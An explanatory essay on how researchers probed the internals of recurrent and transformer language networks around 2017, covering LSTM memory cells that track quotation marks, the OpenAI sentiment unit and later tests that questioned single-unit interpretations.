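# How researchers looked inside neural language networks around 2017, and what they found

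## The language networks of 2017 and the questions asked of them

A neural language network is a computer program that turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers in a long series of steps to produce an output, such as a translation, a verdict that a film review is favourable, or a guess at the next word. The multipliers, called weights or parameters, come from training rather than being written by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts them little by little, over many examples, to make the output less wrong. By 2017 networks of this kind had replaced many of the older systems for processing language, but their designers could not say how a given output came about. Researchers trying to find out used mostly simple methods. They plotted the numbers inside the network as it processed a sentence, trained a second classifier on those numbers, overwrote them,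 or altered the input and watched the output.

### Word vectors and recurrent networks

A network calculates only with numbers, so each word must first become a vector, which is a list of numbers. The simplest scheme gives every word in the vocabulary its own position in the list, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else. These "one-hot" vectors carry no information about meaning, since any two of them are equally far apart. Most networks therefore multiply the one-hot vector by a matrix of weights to get a shorter vector, called a word vector or embedding. Training sets these numbers along with all the other weights, and words used in similar ways tend to end up close together. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, gave each of 160,000 English words a vector of 1,000 numbers.

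Sentences vary in length, and a recurrent network copes with this by processing one word (or one character) at a time and carrying a summary forward. In its plain form, as Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write it for a single layer, the rule is

hₜ = tanh(W[xₜ, hₜ₋₁])

Here xₜ is the vector of the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the summary from the previous step, and the brackets mean the two are joined end to end. The matrix W holds the weights, which are the same at every step, and tanh squeezes each result to between −1 and 1. The vector hₜ is the hidden state. Each number in it is a unit, or neuron, and the value the unit takes on a given input is its activation. To predict the next word, the network multiplies hₜ by another matrix to get one score for each word in the vocabulary. It then applies the softmax function, which raises *e*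 to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the final values are positive and add to 1.

The plain rule is hard to train on long texts. Training works out how to change each weight by passing an error signal backwards through the steps, and in a plain recurrent network that signal tends to shrink towards nothing, or to explode, after many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, was a remedy for the shrinking. It adds a second vector, the memory cells cₜ, and three sets of gates:

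i = σ(W₁[xₜ, hₜ₋₁])

f = σ(W₂[xₜ, hₜ₋₁])

o = σ(W₃[xₜ, hₜ₋₁])

g = tanh(W₄[xₜ, hₜ₋₁])

cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplication unit by unit, so each memory cell has its own three gates. The forget gate f sets how much of the old value the cell keeps. The vector g holds candidate new values between −1 and 1, and the input gate i sets how much of each candidate the network adds. The output gate o sets how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. A cell that holds 0.9 will still hold 0.9 after a hundred characters if f stays at 1 and i stays at 0. If f stays at 0.9 instead, about 12 per cent of the value remains after twenty steps. When f is 0 and i is 1, the cell replaces the old value with the candidate.

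The plus sign in the fifth line matters most because, during training, the error signal passes backwards through a sum undiminished. The signal can therefore travel a long way along a memory cell until it meets a forget gate near 0. When Karpathy and colleagues trained networks of nearly equal size to predict *War and Peace* character by character, a two-layer LSTM at their third size setting had a lower prediction error (1.137) than the plain network (1.256). The gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative, did about as well as the LSTM. It has no separate memory cells; it computes a candidate hidden state and uses a gate to mix the candidate with the old state.

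### From one sentence to another

Translation needs a network that can produce a sentence of a different length from the one it received. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, joined two recurrent networks to do this. The encoder compresses the source words into one fixed-length vector. The decoder starts from that vector and produces the translation word by word, taking each word it has produced as input to the next step. Training adjusts both networks together to raise the probability of the correct translation.

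Sutskever and colleagues built a large version whose LSTMs had four layers of 1,000 cells each. Each cell has a memory value and a hidden value, so the decoder receives every source sentence as 8,000 numbers, whatever its length. The network had 384 million parameters and took about ten days to train on eight graphics processors.

Translation researchers compare such systems by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100. As Doddington (2002) describes it, the score rises with the share of a translation's word sequences that also occur in human reference translations, and a penalty applies if the translation's length differs much from theirs. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed the score in *BLEU* as a quick and cheap substitute for human judges, and reported that it correlates highly with the judges' evaluations.

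On a standard English-to-French test set, Sutskever and colleagues reached a BLEU score of 34.8, against 33.3 for an older kind of system that assembled translations from a table of phrases. They got 34.8 by averaging five networks, and the best single network scored 30.6. Small differences in BLEU deserve some caution because scoring scripts give different results. The strongest competing system that year scored 37.0 by one method and 35.8 by another.

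### Attention

A fixed-length vector has to hold everything the decoder will need. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this was a bottleneck, so they let the decoder draw on the encoder's hidden state at every source word. Their encoder runs over the sentence forwards and backwards and joins the two hidden states at each word, so that each position reflects the words on both sides of it.

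Before producing each word of the translation, the decoder goes through three steps. It computes a score eⱼ for every source position j, which measures how well the decoder's current state s matches the encoder's state hⱼ there. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights aⱼ. The decoder then takes the average of the encoder's states, each counted according to its weight, and uses the resulting vector v to choose the next word:

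eⱼ = score(s, hⱼ)

aⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

v = Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ

Bahdanau and colleagues computed the score with a small separate network. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) tried simpler functions. The simplest is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results.

Suppose a network is translating "the white house" into French. It has written "la" and is about to write "maison". To keep the arithmetic short, let every state consist of two numbers, and let the decoder's state be (2, 1).

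| Source word | Encoder state | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| white | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| house | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 |

The weighted average is 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (1, 1), or (0.91, 0.76). Two thirds of the weight is on the position of "house". The softmax exaggerates the differences between scores. The scores 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced, but each weight is *e*, or about 2.7, times the one before.

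Attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8 when Bahdanau and colleagues trained both designs on the same sentences of up to 50 words. Their network scored 21.5 even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, which still beat the basic design trained on the longer ones. The basic design's scores also fell sharply as sentences grew longer, while the new design's held up. These results are good evidence for the bottleneck. Attention also appealed to people who wanted to look inside the network, because its weights form a table of source words against translated words that a person can print and read. Researchers later disputed whether such a table explains the translation.

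*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) introduced the transformer, which dropped recurrence altogether. In each layer, every position gathers information from other positions by attention, and no hidden state passes from word to word. The transformer scored 28.4 on an English-to-German translation test, more than 2 points above the best earlier result, and took much less time to train. Studies of how networks work lag behind new designs, so most of those from 2015 to 2018 examined recurrent networks, usually LSTMs. Today's language systems are much larger transformers. They still represent text as vectors of activations and compute attention weights, so methods for studying those can carry over, but findings about forget gates and memory cells are specific to the older LSTM design.

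### Why the weights are not an explanation

Anyone who has a trained network can print every weight and activation. But *Reading a neural network's mind*, a December 2017 MIT News article on one group's attempts to analyse translation networks, called it "nigh impossible" to deduce from the weights what algorithm they encode.

The number of weights is part of the reason. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, recall that in 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland cut down a network for the English past tense to eight input and eight output units, and could then describe it completely. Nobody can describe a network with 384 million parameters that way by hand.

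The networks of 2017 were hard to interpret partly because of their size and partly because they learned their own features. In many older systems, designers chose the features, such as a word's part of speech or its ending, and training gave each one a weight, so a reader could at least in principle look up how much a feature counted. In the 2017 networks, designers supplied the text and the desired output, and training filled in everything between. Each weight records only how strongly one activation affects another, and what either activation represents depends on the weights before and after it.

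Elman (1990) had pointed out in *Finding Structure in Time* that a single unit's activation may be uninterpretable in isolation, because the pattern over all the units carries the meaning. For example, the activations of two units might add up to a positive number whenever the subject of the sentence is singular and to a negative number whenever it is plural. Each unit on its own can be high or low in either case, so someone who looks at them one at a time may well miss the distinction.

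The people who built these systems had the weights but knew they didn't fully understand the networks. Sutskever and colleagues found that their network translated much better when they fed it the source sentence backwards, which raised its BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6, one of the largest gains in their work. They thought reversal made training easier by bringing the first words of the source close to the first words of the translation, but wrote that they had no complete explanation. They had also expected the benefit to appear in the early part of each translation, and were surprised when long sentences improved as well.

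### Encoded, used, computed

The question "How does the network do it?" combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is what information the network holds. A network encodes a property, such as the tense of a sentence, if someone can predict the property from the network's internal vectors, called representations. The second is what the output depends on. A network uses a property if changing that property in the representation changes the output. The third is what steps the network takes to get from input to output.

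An invented network for judging film reviews illustrates the difference. Its hidden state has two numbers, b and n. b goes up by 1 at every favourable word and down by 1 at every unfavourable one, while n counts all the words so far. The output, σ(2b + 0 × n), is the probability that the review is favourable, so n affects neither the output nor b. After "a dull, slow film", b is −2, n is 4, and the output is 0.02.

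A researcher who trains a classifier to predict a review's length from this hidden state will succeed every time, because n is the length. This shows that the network encodes length, but not that it treats long reviews differently. If the researcher overwrites n with 400, the output is still 0.02, but if she sets b to 2 instead, the output jumps to 0.98. The hidden state encodes both properties, but the network uses only b to produce its output. A trained network can retain an unused number like n because training penalises wrong outputs, and n doesn't cause any.

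A second network could keep separate counts of favourable and unfavourable words, p and q, and output σ(2p − 2q). It would give the same verdict as the first on every review, but the first keeps a running balance while the second subtracts at the end. Testing them on reviews can't reveal this difference, so researchers would have to examine the hidden states.

Researchers usually approached the first question with a probe, a classifier trained on the representations of a network whose weights are fixed. The second question requires an intervention, which means overwriting or removing an internal value while the network is running, as with n and b above. Belinkov and Glass wrote in 2018 that most of the studies in their survey found correlations without testing what the encoded information causes. They cite a translation study in which this difference may have mattered. In that 2017 study,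 Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained a classifier that recovered tense from a translation network's sentence vectors about 90 per cent of the time, but only 79 per cent of the network's translations had the right tense. They concluded that the decoder loses part of the information. The eleven-point gap hints at unused information but hardly measures it, because the two percentages measure different things and a translation can get its tense wrong for other reasons.

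### Elman's analyses, 1989 to 1991

Researchers were already looking inside language networks a generation before 2017. Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wanted to know whether a network could learn grammatical categories from word order alone. His simple recurrent network copied the values of its hidden units at each step into a set of "context units", which served as extra input at the next step. This design is much the same as the plain recurrent network described above.

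In the best known of his 1990 experiments, Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, such as "woman smash plate", and joined them into a stream of 27,354 words. Each word was a one-hot vector, so nothing in the input marked "woman" as a noun or as human. He trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word. After six passes through the stream, he froze the weights, ran the stream through once more, and saved the hidden state at every word. He then averaged the states for each of the 29 words and used a clustering program to group the averages by similarity. The resulting tree separated verbs from nouns. It divided the nouns into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the verbs by whether they take an object.

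The researcher Tony Plate pointed out a problem with averaging the hidden states for each word. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same kinds of words, so the averages for two nouns would resemble each other even if the network had learnt nothing. Elman therefore clustered all the individual hidden states without averaging. He got the same tree, with finer branches for single occurrences, and no occurrence of one word was grouped among those of another. This shows that the tree was not a product of averaging, but it does not quite settle how much of the tree is due to training. Testing that would require the same clustering on an untrained network.

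He also replaced "man" throughout the sentences with a new word, "zog", whose one-hot vector the network had never received, and ran the new sentences through the frozen network. In the tree, "zog" took the place that "man" had held. Training had never changed the weights for "zog", so its position came from the words around it. The test supports Plate's point about the influence of context, and it also shows that what looked like a representation of a word was in large part a representation of where the word occurs.

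Averages and trees don't show how a network's hidden state changes from word to word. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) used sentences with relative clauses, in which the verb had to agree with a subject that might be several words back. A network with 70 hidden units failed when trained on the full mixture of sentences from the start, but learnt the task when trained on the simple sentences first. Elman could not plot 70 dimensions, so he used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the hidden state's position along one of these directions after each word.

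The second direction tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. The two curves separate at the first word and stay apart through "who boys chase", where the words are identical. They come together at the main verb, after which the number of the subject no longer matters. The timing makes it plausible that the network uses this quantity to choose the verb, but this remains an inference because Elman plotted the quantity without altering it.

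The same network also provided an early example of information with no apparent use. Its hidden states differed between the first and second relative clauses of "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", although the prediction task gives no reason to distinguish them. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had trained Elman's kind of network on strings from a small artificial grammar, clustered its hidden states, and found that they contained information about the entire path through the grammar. Elman reports that they later found that some of this information played no part in the task.

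Researchers were still plotting activations over time, grouping words by hidden state and looking for directions that follow a grammatical property when Belinkov and Glass surveyed the field in 2018. Elman had used a few dozen words and a grammar he wrote himself. His experiments left open whether such legible patterns would also appear in a network trained on real text, which has thousands of different words as well as quotation marks, brackets and line breaks.

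## Memory cells that track quotation marks and line length

Karpathy and colleagues looked for interpretable patterns in networks trained to predict the next character of a text from the ones before it. They used two real texts, *War and Peace* (3.26 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). The novel is nearly all plain English, while the code is full of brackets, comments and indented blocks. The networks had between about 50,000 and 1.3 million weights, far fewer than Sutskever's translation network.

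A person can choose weights by hand that make an LSTM cell track whether the text is inside a quotation. The gates hold the cell's value steady at ordinary characters, and each quotation mark switches it from low to high or from high to low. Training doesn't guarantee such a cell, so Karpathy and colleagues wanted to know whether an LSTM trained on real text would learn one.

### Colouring text by the value of a cell

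The researchers ran text through a trained LSTM and recorded the value of one memory cell at every character. Each step can add to a cell's value, so it can grow beyond 1. They therefore squeezed it with tanh and coloured the result on a scale from red at −1 to blue at +1. They then printed each character in the cell's colour at that point, so a reader could quickly see whether the colour flipped at every quotation mark and nowhere else.

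Several memory cells in the best networks tracked recognizable features of the text. One cell's value started high on each line and fell slowly with each character until the next line break. Another cell was on inside quotations. In the Linux code, some cells turned on inside comments and strings, or inside the brackets after an "if", and one cell's value rose as the code became more deeply indented.

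The quotation cell held its value through a passage of about 230 characters, even though training, to save computation, passed the error signal back through only 100 steps. If the network failed to predict a closing quotation mark, the signal could adjust how it had processed the previous 100 characters but could not reach an opening mark 230 characters back. Training therefore never directly rewarded the network for holding a value that long.

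Karpathy and colleagues suggested that such cells first develop on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then carry over to longer ones. This is plausible because an LSTM applies the same weights at every step. A rule such as "keep the value unless this character is a quotation mark" does not depend on the quotation's length, so if it works for 50 characters it will work for 230, provided the cell loses very little of its value at each step. A forget gate fixed at 0.99 would leave only about 10 per cent of the value after 230 steps, so the gate was probably even closer to 1, or the cell received small additions along the way.

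They also had some evidence that the LSTM learned short patterns before longer ones. They compared it during training with simple networks whose input was only the last one, two, three or more characters. The LSTM's predictions at first resembled those of the one-character network, then those of the two-, three- and four-character networks in turn. The researchers thought this might help explain why Sutskever's translation network did better on reversed sentences.

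### How long the gates stay open

The coloured text shows one cell at a time, so to describe all the cells together, Karpathy and colleagues measured how often each gate was near its limits. They called a gate "right-saturated" when its value was above 0.9 and "left-saturated" when it was below 0.1. Several forget gates were almost always right-saturated, so their cells kept adding to old values and rarely cleared them. No forget gate was left-saturated all the time, so every cell used some memory of the past. No output gate was always open or always shut.

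Unlike the gates in higher layers, those in the first layer mostly stayed at intermediate values. Karpathy and colleagues found this in all their models but could not explain it. In the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the first layer barely used its previous hidden state.

These statistics are consistent with long memory but do not establish it, because a cell whose forget gate stays just above the 0.9 threshold still loses most of its value within 20 characters. They also do not show what the stored values represent.

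### A comparison with counting

A network that uses information from far back should predict better than a model without access to it. Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with n-gram models, which predict the next character from counts of what followed the same few characters in the training text. The longest n-gram model used the previous 20 characters. They compared the models by their loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the character that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

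| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux code |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram, 7 characters | 1.194 | 0.982 |
| n-gram, 20 characters | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| Best GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |

For the novel, Karpathy and colleagues compared a loss of 1.077 with one of 1.195, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.34 and 0.30 for the correct character. The 1.077 came from a three-layer GRU rather than an LSTM, but this makes little difference to the argument because the best LSTM's loss was only 0.005 higher. For the Linux code, they compared the LSTM's loss of 0.84 with one of 0.889.

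They called this weak evidence that the networks use information from more than 20 characters back. One reason for caution is that the n-gram models used a smoothing method designed for words. The networks could also have outperformed them by making better use of the last 20 characters, because a network can treat similar contexts alike, while an n-gram model depends on the same characters having appeared in its training data. The table gives some support to this explanation, since the n-gram model gained nothing on *War and Peace* from going beyond seven characters.

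Splitting the results by predicted character gives better evidence. In *War and Peace*, the LSTM's clearest advantage was on line breaks, which come about 70 characters apart, far more than a 20-character model can cover. In the Linux code, the LSTM did much better on brackets and white space.

The closing brace, which ends a block of code, allowed a finer test because the matching opening brace may be tens or hundreds of characters earlier. When the braces were within 20 characters of each other, the LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-character model. Its advantage grew up to a distance of about 60 characters. Beyond that, the advantage slowly shrank according to one version of the paper, but stayed level according to the version Karpathy and colleagues presented at a 2016 workshop. Braces are harder to track than quotations because blocks can sit inside other blocks. Still, a quotation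 cell that holds for 230 characters looks more like the network's best performance than its usual one.

The network was also quite selective in what it carried forward. Karpathy and colleagues counted an error wherever the correct character had a probability below 0.5, and their best LSTM made errors on 42 per cent of the test characters in *War and Peace*. If it failed to predict the letters of a name such as "Mary", it almost always failed in the same way when the name came up again a few words later. An LSTM 26 times smaller made about 44,000 more errors, but an n-gram model with at most nine characters of context could have avoided 36,000 of those. Making the network larger had therefore mostly improved its handling of nearby text.

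### Reading a cell and testing it

Karpathy and colleagues picked the cells by eye. Karpathy estimated that about 5 per cent of cells had learnt something interesting and interpretable, and most of the others had no pattern that a person could name. Searching through many cells for a few interpretable ones is a reasonable way to show that such cells exist, which was the original claim, but it does not explain the rest. The team also did not report how often a cell's value was wrong, for instance how many quotations the quotation cell missed.

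The researchers did not alter any cell to see whether the predictions changed. The LSTM's success with brackets and line breaks is good evidence that the network as a whole uses information about them, and the coloured text shows cells that encode such information. But the network might rely on other cells that carry the same information, or on a combination of many, and the cell that is easy to interpret might contribute little. Forcing the quotation cell to its "off" value in the middle of a quotation, and checking whether the probability of a closing mark falls, would test this directly. Other researchers later ran tests of this kind on a unit that tracks sentiment and on units that track grammatical number.

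It can also be unclear what a cell tracks. In a text with lines of about 70 characters, a cell whose value decays along each line could be counting characters or something that correlates with them, such as words. Testing the cell on the same text broken into lines of 40 characters, or on text with unusually long words, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

### Searching for other passages with the same pattern

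People who browse coloured text tend to remember the passages that fit what they expect. *LSTMVis*, a tool by Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), makes the browsing more systematic. The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool finds the cells whose values stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can also require that the values be below it just before or just after the phrase.

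The tool then searches the rest of the text. For each candidate passage, it finds the set S₂ of cells that are on throughout, and ranks the passage by the number of cells in both sets, |S₁ ∩ S₂|. Suppose cells 4, 17 and 52 are on for the selected phrase. A passage with all three on ranks above one with only two. If two passages tie, the one with fewer additional cells on comes first. The user sees the top 50 matches, with labels such as parts of speech beside them. If the user guessed that these cells mark noun phrases, but half the matches are something else, the user has reason to doubt the guess.

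Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of nested brackets, where they knew the right answer. When they selected the start of a stretch at the fourth level of nesting, the matches were other stretches of various lengths at that level. They then tried it on a network trained to predict the next word of newspaper text. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, which began with different words, and selecting "has invited" returned verb phrases.

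They wrote that the tool alone can't confirm or rule out such a hypothesis, so they ran a separate analysis. For every multi-word phrase in a labelled collection, they computed which cells were on, then plotted the patterns using principal component analysis. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into largely separate regions. This is much stronger evidence than a handful of matches because it covers all the phrases, not only those that resemble the selected one. But since they changed no cell, it is evidence only about what the network encodes, not about whether the network uses that information.

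Researchers also found that single cells with a readable meaning were rare in networks trained on text, apart from cells for quotation marks, brackets and commas. But in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, single cells could be quite meaningful. One turned on at the start of a standard chord progression and off when it resolved. So the cells in Karpathy's networks may be readable in large part because of what they track. Quotation marks and brackets follow strict rules, and one on-off value is enough to represent them, while noun phrases took a pattern over several cells.

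### One unit, several meanings

A search can only find passages that are in the text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018, and its last layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers. The researchers ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the network and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that gave a chosen unit its highest values.

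The main example is unit 221. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Any one of these lists would have convinced most readers that they knew what the unit represented.

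To see how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for 25 randomly chosen units, but in only 14 per cent of sets of randomly drawn sentences. The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit across the four collections. For "random directions", which score each sentence by an arbitrary mixture of all 768 units, both annotators found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets. The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Bolukbasi's paper gives no confidence intervals, but these figures give no evidence that single units are easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures.

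Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the highest-scoring sentences in each come from different regions too. Sentences close together in that space tend to be alike, so the top ten for almost any direction will have something in common. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set of sentences, and another found 1.6.

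The researchers found some real structure when they checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's value rose. Within a single collection, between 23 and 30 per cent of the pairs of unit and word showed such a trend, compared with under 2 per cent by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of the pairs showed it in all four collections, although chance would produce almost none. So most of the regularities found in one collection were absent from at least one of the others.

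Karpathy's cells are less vulnerable to this problem than BERT's units. Coloured text shows a cell's low values as well as its high ones, and a program can check whether text is inside a quotation, unlike a loose theme that ten sentences share. Each memory cell in an LSTM also has its own gates, which is a reason to expect single cells to matter more than arbitrary mixtures of them. But Karpathy and colleagues examined each network only on the kind of text it was trained on, and did not compare the cells with random directions.

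### Explanations of single units since then

Researchers have since used language models to interpret units. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the units of the much smaller GPT-2, such as "activates for military related words". The explanations matched the actual activations well for more than 1,000 units, with a correlation of at least 0.8, but not for the vast majority.

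Scores like this one also need checking. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) put many common scores through two simple tests and found that many did not change even after massive changes to the labels that mark where a concept is present. For example, suppose a score is the share of quoted characters at which a cell is on. Deleting half of the "quoted" labels at random leaves the score about the same, even though the cell is now on at thousands of characters labeled as unquoted.

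A low score may also mean that a unit has no single meaning. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) calls the assumption of one concept per unit flawed, and gives a unit several descriptions where necessary. Many researchers have moved away from single units. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they increasingly study "features", patterns across many units that correspond to a concept, and they expect that raising or suppressing a feature will change the output accordingly.

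The same demand now applies to claims about units. *CRANE* (2026) points out that even if a unit responds to one particular language, altering it may not impair the network in that language. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined small sets of units said to detect and influence false statements by language models. The detection held up across models and datasets, and altering the units had a larger effect than altering random units in the same layer. But the selection was not unique, so the chosen units could not be considered the only place where the network handles false statements. A quotation cell might likewise pass an intervention test while other cells carry much of the same information.

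## A single unit that tracks sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. This is a much vaguer property than the strict typographic rules followed by the cells that Karpathy and colleagues picked out by eye. Radford and colleagues also overwrote the unit's value, which nobody did with Karpathy's cells. The three worked at OpenAI and wanted a network that would learn a useful representation of text without labels; they had not set out to find such a unit. They suspected that earlier attempts had done poorly on sentiment because the networks were too small and had been trained on novels, which have little in common with reviews of consumer goods.

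### Predicting the next byte of a review

The researchers trained the network on 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion bytes (in plain English text, a byte is one character). It had one layer of 4,096 units and was trained only to predict the next byte. It was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant that first multiplies the old hidden state by a vector computed from the current byte, so the effect of the same history can vary with that byte. One pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors. The finished network averaged 1.12 bits per byte, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.46 for the correct byte.

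To classify a new text, Radford and colleagues ran it through the frozen network, took the 4,096 cell values after the last byte, and squeezed them with tanh. They then trained a logistic regression on labelled examples. It gives each value xⱼ a weight wⱼ and computes the probability that the text is favourable:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

They tested this on the binary Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from film reviews marked positive or negative. The classifier was right 91.8 per cent of the time, against 90.2 per cent for the previous best, a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a post about the same work, the classifier needed only 11 labelled sentences to match an earlier network trained on all 6,920, and 232 to match the previous record.

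### How an L1 penalty exposes a unit

Eleven examples are far too few to set 4,096 weights independently. The classifier could manage because training it minimised the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights:

error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

This is an L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. The penalty grows by λ for each unit a weight moves away from zero, however small the weight is. A weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it lowers the error at a faster rate than λ. The more common L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights. A square barely changes near zero, so under L2 even a barely useful value usually keeps a small nonzero weight.

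OpenAI's researchers noticed that the L1 classifier used surprisingly few units, and that one stood out for how much it contributed. The distribution of that unit's final values on film reviews had two humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive.

L1 selection can make a unit look irrelevant even when it holds exactly the same information as the unit the classifier uses. Suppose unit A is 1 on favourable reviews and −1 on unfavourable ones, and unit B carries the same signal at half the size, 0.5 and −0.5. The classifier can reach a score of ±2 with a weight of 2 on A, for a penalty of 2λ, or with a weight of 4 on B, for a penalty of 4λ. Any mixture has a penalty in between, so an L1 classifier puts all the weight on A and none on B. For the same score, the L2 penalty is smallest with weights of 1.6 on A and 0.8 on B, so an L2 classifier uses both units.

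The procedure doesn't always single out one unit. *BARTSmiles* (2022) applied it to a network trained on molecules. On one task, the best single unit scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and seven units together scored 0.987.

### What a gap of 0.58 points supports

Radford and colleagues next used only this unit to classify full-length film reviews from IMDB, by whether its final value was above or below a threshold. This method classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly. The classifier with all 4,096 units reached 92.88 per cent, and the best system then available reached 94.09 per cent. Because the other units added only 0.58 points, they inferred that almost all the network's information about sentiment was in this one unit.

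The gap supports them in one sense, because a linear classifier that already has the unit's final value gains little from the other units. But the other units could still be informative on their own. In the example above, adding B to A improves nothing, yet B alone would classify every review correctly. To find out whether the unit is the only store of this information or one copy among several, a researcher has to delete the unit and train a classifier on those that remain. Radford and colleagues reported no such test.

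Results were weaker on Yelp's reviews of businesses. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by only a little over one point as the number of examples grew ten-thousandfold. With the full set of 598,000 reviews, it was 95.22 per cent, slightly below the 95.64 per cent of a linear classifier that used the 500,000 most frequent short sequences in the text. Radford and colleagues suggested that a network trained on product reviews may have learned nothing about hospitality or atmosphere, that a byte-level network may focus on the last few sentences, and that a linear classifier on fixed features eventually stops improving with more data. They didn't test these explanations.

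### Fixing the unit's value

Like Karpathy's group, the OpenAI researchers coloured text by the value of their unit. The value shifted sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous". It also shifted at the ends of sentences, sometimes more than at the emotional words themselves.

They then generated text with the network, feeding each output byte back in as the next input and holding the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 throughout. With the unit at 1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, it produced complaints about blank packages and broken products. This is evidence that the unit's value affects the output. OpenAI called the unit a "direct dial" for sentiment.

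The evidence, however, is a page of random samples, and two of the negative ones open with praise ("Great little item", "Like the cover, Fits good"). The researchers did not count how often the sentiment came out as intended, or have people judge the samples without knowing the setting. They also did not compare the samples with text generated while the unit was free, so it is hard to say how much the positive setting added. If most Amazon reviews are favourable, the network would often write favourable ones anyway. The researchers did not hold other units at extreme values to see whether those also changed the sentiment. The negative samples make it very plausible that the unit has an effect, but how large the effect is and whether it is specific to this unit are unknown.

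### Deleting the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), at the Toronto company Kira Systems, ran the missing deletion test in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They first retrained the network from scratch. One unit again dominated the classifier, but with the opposite sign, so that high values meant a negative review. The chip company NVIDIA had also found a unit with reversed sign in its own reproduction, so the phenomenon is not an accident of one training run.

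Using OpenAI's original weights, they trained classifiers on all the units, on the sentiment unit alone, and on every other unit. The figures are the percentages of reviews classified correctly in four sets.

| Units available | Stanford | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All but the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
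| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and raised it slightly on the Stanford sentences. The other 4,095 units together did better than the sentiment unit alone on every set. The other units therefore also carry information about sentiment, a possibility the 0.58-point gap had left open.

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit on the Stanford sentences. They took this as evidence against the unit's importance. But the result also suggests that the unit is unusual, since it took about a hundred random units to match it. They also found a few other single units that came close to it.

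The researchers removed the unit from the classifier's input but left it in place while the network processed the review. Units in an LSTM affect one another at every step, so the others may have got some of their sentiment information from the deleted one. The experiment therefore shows that the final state encodes sentiment in many places, but not whether the network needs the unit. Testing that would require holding the unit at a neutral value during processing and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

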